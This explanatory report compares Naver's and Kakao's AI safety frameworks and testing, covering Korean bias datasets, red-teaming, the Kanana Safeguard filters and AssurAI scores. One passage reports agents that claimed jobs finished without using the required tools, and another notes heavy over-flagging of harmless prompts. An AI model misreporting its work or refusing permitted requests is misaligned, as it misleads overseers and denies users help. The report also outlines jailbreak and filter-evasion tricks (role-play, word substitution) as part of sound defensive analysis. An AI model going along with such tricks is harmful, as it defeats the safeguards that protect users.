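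Under ASF Beta, adding the payment function would not trigger an early test, because the underlying model has not become six times larger. The misuse matrix could still delay or prevent the launch, depending on how Naver classified the agent. If Naver treated shopping as a general purpose, the agent would probably fall in the "withhold" cell until the team added safeguards, such as a spending limit and a confirmation screen. If Naver treated an agent with payment powers as a special-purpose system, the same need for safeguards would put it in the "do not deploy" cell.

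Under ASF 2.0, the team would consult the AI Safety Center while planning the agent. Ordinary shopping probably falls in the general domain, and the scope is broad because the agent could have millions of users. The team would have to set up the spending limit and confirmation screen before launch, but would not need the impact assessment that the matrix reserves for its top category. That could change if the agent also decided whether to lend the user money, since loan screening can count as high-impact AI. Naver would then evaluate whether the agent met its unpublished standards.

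At Kakao, the department would apply for a review, and the AI Safety team would test the agent and consult the other specialists. Kakao wrote its three-grade release rule for models, but suppose it applied the same grades to the agent and rated it high. The department then adds the confirmation screen, and the error rate falls to one in 20,000, or 50 wrong orders a month. If the new grade is medium, the department completes the checklist and asks the ERM Committee for approval.

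All three procedures would probably lead to similar safeguards, but none makes clear in advance whether 50 wrong orders a month, or even 2,000, would be acceptable.

### Naver against its Seoul promises

Two independent comparisons from December 2025 cover ASF Beta but not ASF 2.0. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, checks twelve published company policies for nine elements. Naver's policy has five: safeguards at deployment, conditions for halting deployment, a timetable for evaluations, accountability and a plan for updates. It lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. It is also the only one of the twelve with no measures to protect model weights from theft. METR does not list Samsung Electronics, the other Korean signatory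 of the Seoul commitments, among the companies that have published a policy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Naver scored 10 percent overall, ahead of only the Canadian developer Cohere, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent.

Naver received 90 percent for the frequency of its evaluations, second only to Anthropic, and 90 percent for board oversight, level with OpenAI. But it scored zero for showing that it tries as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities in its tests. Frequent testing is much less useful if the tests are too weak to reveal those abilities.

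Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 10 percent on halting development or deployment when safeguards fall short, although METR credits it with conditions for halting deployment. The two results are compatible because METR records only whether a policy contains the element, while Stelling and colleagues also grade how precise it is and whether it covers development. Naver promises to wait until it has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks, but does not define what is sufficient.

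Naver's 10 percent score measures its framework against criteria that Stelling and colleagues took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a standard they call aspirational. It is not the share of its Seoul promises that Naver kept. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly.

A direct comparison with the commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, is fairer. The judgements in this table are inferences from Naver's two texts:

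| Seoul commitment | ASF Beta | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and across the life cycle | Yes, with a timetable for frontier models | Yes, mainly for services |
| Set thresholds that people can test, and explain them | No | No |
| Describe safeguards, including security for weights | Partly; nothing on weights | Partly; nothing on weights |
| Do not develop or deploy if the risk stays too high | Deployment only | No explicit rule |
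| Assign roles and responsibilities | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Explain how outsiders take part | Partly | Partly, with a larger role for experts |

ASF Beta met Naver's commitment to publish a framework and partly met the others, but it lacked the thresholds on which the commitments depend. ASF 2.0 improves the division of responsibilities but still has no thresholds. It also drops the explicit refusal to deploy, unless ASF Beta still applies alongside it. If HyperCLOVA X falls outside the commitments' definition of frontier AI, the case that Naver broke its promise is weaker, but Naver also promised very little by signing.

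The commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. Naver has explained why it shifted its focus from models to services, but not why the new version omits the testing timetable and the "do not deploy" rule.

Kakao never signed these commitments, but its "high" grade is closer to a threshold than anything in Naver's two frameworks, because a model graded "high" in testing cannot be released. To meet the Seoul standard, Kakao would also have to publish its definition of "high" so that others could tell whether a model met that definition.

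## How HyperCLOVA X and Kanana are tested and filtered

Nearly all the safety results that Naver and Kakao have published concern whether their models write hateful, biased or otherwise harmful answers. Naver built Korean datasets for such tests early, but its best-known scores date from 2024. Kakao started later and has published more since, including three filter models that anyone can download. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its models could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

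### Naver's Korean datasets

Naver says in ASF Beta that it applies three datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, to HyperCLOVA X. Naver's *Safe and trustworthy language models* (2024) explains what the datasets contain. The examples below are illustrations, not items from the datasets.

SQuARe covers questions that are harmless in themselves but easy to answer badly, because they are contentious, raise an ethical issue or ask for a prediction. It has 49,000 questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones. For example, an acceptable answer to whether women should do military service might set out the main positions, while an unacceptable one might insult one sex. Naver had an earlier HyperCLOVA model write questions and answers using Korean news headlines. A filter then picked out the ambiguous ones for people to label, and Naver repeated the cycle three times.

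KoSBi measures prejudice against 72 social groups, defined by 15 attributes such as age, religion and place of birth. Each of its 34,000 items pairs a context with a safe or harmful sentence. For example, "A man from another province has joined our accounts team" could be followed by the safe sentence "He starts on Monday" or the harmful one "We should count the cash."

KoBBQ has 76,000 sets of questions that can lead a model to guess. For example, a question might describe a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them found the new phone confusing. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can know. A model that keeps choosing the grandfather gets a worse bias score. Naver adapted KoBBQ from an American dataset after a large survey to check which American stereotypes also exist in South Korea.

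A dataset like KoSBi can also train a filter. *KoSBi* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a classifier that picks safe sentences from several generated by a model. The filtered output became safer as the model generated more sentences to choose from. Increasing the model's size did not have the same effect. HyperCLOVA models with 6.9 to 82 billion parameters had average safety scores between 0.575 and 0.589, and OpenAI's GPT-3 generally did better than all of them.

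### Red-teaming and the 2024 scores

Naver has run a red team since the first half of 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. Its members write prompts that combine a topic, such as illegal activities, with an attack method, such as role-play or a false premise. When they asked HyperCLOVA X whether it was curious about what would happen if someone sprayed hydrochloric acid on passers-by, it declined to answer. Naver uses the answers and the team's judgements in further training. By August 2024 the team was regularly testing 14 areas, which Naver said included violence, factual errors and copyright infringement.

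On 11 April 2024 about 700 members of the public attacked models from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and the startup FortyTwoMaru. Naver calls the event "our first Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge", although Asia Business Daily names the science ministry as host. Participants looked for failures in seven areas:

- human rights violations;
- disinformation;
- inconsistency;
- cyberattacks;
- bias and discrimination;
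- illegal content;
- jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

Naver writes that participants got models to give biased or discriminatory answers, but not how often or whose models gave them.

The same month, Naver published safety scores for HyperCLOVA X. Its average for truthfulness and lack of bias was 67.32, about six or seven points above Meta's LLaMA 2 and the highest among the models Naver compared. Red-teamers also rated answers from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) reports that one version, HCX-S, scored about 4.2, level with GPT-4, while another, HCX-L, scored 3.82. Ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.6. Matching GPT-4 was a good result in 2024, but an average of 4.2 out of 7 still allows for many bad answers.

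These scores are for older models. Naver has since introduced newer ones in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). The old scores are poor evidence about the new models, because retraining can improve some behaviours and worsen others.

Naver's recent reporting reflects its shift in focus from models to services. According to Lee, Naver says it used CHEC 2.0 to review AI Tab, a service unveiled in June 2026, from design to launch. In September, Naver published an *AI Safety Progress Report* with examples of how its services use ASF 2.0, according to 정. 이데일리 put the number of checks at 10,000. That figure shows how much Naver tested, but it means little without the number and severity of failures.

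Naver does not appear to have published any results from the quarterly loss-of-control evaluations it set as a goal in ASF Beta. Eight would have been due before ASF 2.0 replaced ASF Beta in July 2026. Naver never promised to publish the results, so it may have carried out all eight, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or what it would have counted as a warning sign.

### Kakao's filters

Kakao released three guardrail models, together called Kanana Safeguard, in May 2025. A guardrail model sits between the user and the chatbot and checks what passes through. Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*, a chapter of an online guide, explains how the three divide the work:

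| Model | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | The user's prompt and the AI's answer | Seven kinds of harmful content, coded S1 to S7: hatred, bullying, sexual material, crime (S4), sexual exploitation of children, self-harm or suicide, and false information |
| Safeguard-Siren | The prompt | Adults-only topics (I1), requests for professional advice (I2), personal information (I3), intellectual property (I4) |
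| Safeguard-Prompt | The prompt | Attacks on the model (codes starting with A), such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or reveal hidden ones |

Each model outputs a single token meaning either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category code. If a user asks how to steal a friend's belongings, Kanana Safeguard may return the unsafe token for S4. If the chatbot has refused, the model classifies the request and refusal together as "safe". Siren assigns I2 to a question about disinfecting a cut with soju, a Korean spirit, because bad medical advice could hurt the user.

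Kakao saves money by training its models to give the whole verdict as one token, where an ordinary model might need three to six, produced one after another. The saving matters because a service that checks both prompt and answer runs three models for every message. For the same reason, Kakao uses models of 8 billion parameters for the harder judgements and a smaller one of 2.1 billion for detecting attacks.

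Checking only the chatbot's answers would use fewer resources but be easy to evade. A user could tell the chatbot to write "apple" wherever it means "bomb", and the answer would then look like a recipe. The user's instruction is much easier to spot than the disguised answer. Simple word filters also fail, because Koreans can still understand the word for "bomb" with a digit inserted in the middle.

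Filters make two kinds of mistake, and the F1 score combines them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A filter flags 90, of which 72 really are harmful. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 72/90 = 0.80. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, is 72/100 = 0.72. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) ≈ 0.76

Kakao (2025) announced that Kanana Safeguard had a higher F1 score (a perfect filter scores 1) than leading global models on Korean safety tasks, but did not name those models or give the scores. Kakao built the test set itself and sorted its items into four levels, from cases that a filter must get right to long, complicated or error-filled ones. The claim is plausible because most rival filters come from English-speaking settings, but Kakao had an advantage because it built both the filter and the test.

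Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, published its own measurements of the filter on a documentation page, *Kanana Safeguard*. The filter's F1 scores on four public content-safety datasets ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. On two other datasets, made up of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it wrongly flagged 49 and 59 percent of the prompts. These datasets are mainly in English, and Kakao trained the filter mainly for Korean, so the results don't refute Kakao's claim. But they suggest that a company using the filter for English-speaking customers would block many harmless questions.

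Kakao chose high precision over high recall for Safeguard-Prompt at launch. It judged that blocking an ordinary user was worse than missing an attack, because Kanana Safeguard can still catch a harmful answer later. Kakao also warns that for all three models, "safe" means only that the text fits none of the listed categories.

Kakao says it uses its Kanana Safeguard filter in its major AI services but does not list them. Under a memorandum signed on 25 June 2026, Kakao will also put the filter, its evaluation system and its red-teaming system on the platform of KT Cloud, a cloud computing firm (Kakao, 2026). After that, the companies plan to test the tools with customers and later build a joint platform for managing them. Banks or public bodies could then use Kakao's filters with models that Kakao did not make.

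### The AssurAI test of Kanana-2

In August 2026 Kakao published safety scores for two small models, Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct and Kanana-2-3B-Instruct. It compared them with models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*:

| Size class | Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
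|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The test used AssurAI, a Korean safety benchmark covering 35 risk categories, from hate speech and fraud to overreliance on AI. Its developers, Lim, Han and colleagues (2025), report that experts wrote a tenth of the target number of items as examples for paid online workers, who produced the rest. Three people labelled each item independently, and a panel of experts checked for errors and bias.

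The full AssurAI benchmark has 11,480 items (Kakao, 2025), of which 9,560 are for text, 1,160 for images, 430 for video and 330 for audio. The report on Kanana-2 gives the size as 9,560, counting only the text items, because the two Kanana-2 models handle only text.

A second AI model graded the answers against set criteria, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". This makes thousands of comparisons practical, but the scores reflect the judge's biases. If the judge rates polite refusals highly, a model that refuses too often will look safe.

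Kakao's lead over Gemma may not be meaningful. Lim and colleagues tested four older models on AssurAI and scored their answers from 1 to 5. LG's EXAONE averaged 3.90, Qwen 3.87, Mistral 3.79 and Llama 3.30, and only Llama's gap from the others was statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 0.11-point gap between EXAONE and Mistral would be slightly under 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 by which the smaller Kanana-2 beat Gemma. However, Kakao's scale may work differently, and an item-by-item comparison could detect smaller gaps. Kakao's leads of 0.12 and 0.08 over Qwen are more convincing.

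Kakao was also involved in every stage. Three of its employees, including its AI safety lead, Kim Kyung-hoon, are among the benchmark's authors, and the company tried out the dataset on commercial models during development. It then ran the Kanana-2 test on its own platform and chose the rival models for comparison. Kakao's involvement does not show that the scores are wrong. AssurAI is public, so others can repeat the test, but any developer can also train a model on its questions.

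Kakao released both models on 28 July and announced the scores on 18 August. Kim described the test as an effort to check the models "in advance", but the news report describes a test of models that were already public. Kakao cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. It says it will expand routine pre-release testing to all the models it makes public. It has not said whether 0.70 counts as low, medium or high risk under Kakao ASI, so readers can't tell from the score how Kakao's release rule would apply.

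### Do Korean users need Korean tests?

Both companies argue that safety depends partly on language and culture, and the evidence supports them. Honorifics, slang and altered spellings can hide an insult or an attack from a filter trained on English. A translated bias test also covers the wrong stereotypes. KoBBQ, a Korean bias test, was created because the American original included some stereotypes that South Koreans do not hold and missed others that they do. Kakao found that machine translation could turn an attack prompt into a harmless sentence. When Kakao tried translating with a language model instead, the model followed some of the prompts rather than translating them.

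Naver also links safety to sovereign AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, its founder, Lee Hae-jin, said that search lets people choose among results, while AI gives them one answer. He concluded that safer AI requires a variety of models that respect each region's culture and values, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. In ASF Beta, Naver proposes safety benchmarks for each culture.

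The argument for Korean tests is stronger than the argument for Korean models, because anyone can run a Korean test on a foreign model. In the trial by Lim and colleagues, China's Qwen and France's Mistral did about as well as South Korea's EXAONE. The telecoms company KT has released a benchmark of 5,500 items for ten countries, including Japan, Germany and Türkiye (서, 2026, *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*). A local developer still has the advantage of being able to retrain the model when a test finds a problem.

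Local values can also conflict with safety. Naver's KorNAT dataset includes 4,000 questions about social values, based on a survey of what Koreans believe. A model that matches majority opinion fits the country better, but the majority may be prejudiced against some of the groups that KoSBi is meant to protect.

### Dangerous abilities and agents

AssurAI's weapons category covers whether a model writes content that encourages people to make, modify or smuggle weapons. A dangerous-capability test would instead measure, for example, whether people with no training get further in planning a pathogen with the model's help. A model that refuses to help can still have the capability to do so, and if its weights are public, someone can retrain it to stop refusing. Likewise, AssurAI's category "loss of human agency and autonomy" covers users who stop thinking for themselves, not AI systems that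 people cannot stop.

A second gap is in the testing of agents. Naver already runs a shopping agent, and Kakao says it intends to extend its evaluations to agents, but neither company seems to have published the results of an agent test. A conversation filter is a poor substitute for such testing. Kakao's Safeguard-Prompt, for example, is designed to check what users type, not the sellers' pages that a shopping agent reads.

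In a joint test with Singapore's institute, the Korea AI Safety Institute found that other companies' agents sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive data by mistake while following ordinary instructions (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). Some agents did their tasks well but mishandled data, and some reported a job as finished when they had not used the tools it required. The two institutes published detailed figures in June 2026 but identified the models only by letters.

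The Korean institute also tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. For most of them, it published only the name and the areas tested. Kanana was an exception, and the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, presented its test as the country's first AI safety evaluation. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, earlier described a policy of confidentiality but now plans to publish results as fully as possible unless the company objects. This still gives companies considerable control over what the public learns.

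Naver may soon need much tougher tests. In September 2026 the government chose its cloud subsidiary to develop AI for cybersecurity (김, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발*). Naver Cloud will use HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE to build models in the 700-billion-parameter class, some strengthened for attack and others for defence. Defenders can use an attack model to find security holes before criminals do. But before deciding who may use it, Naver would need to know how well it breaks into real systems, which the company's datasets on bias and sensitive questions cannot measure.
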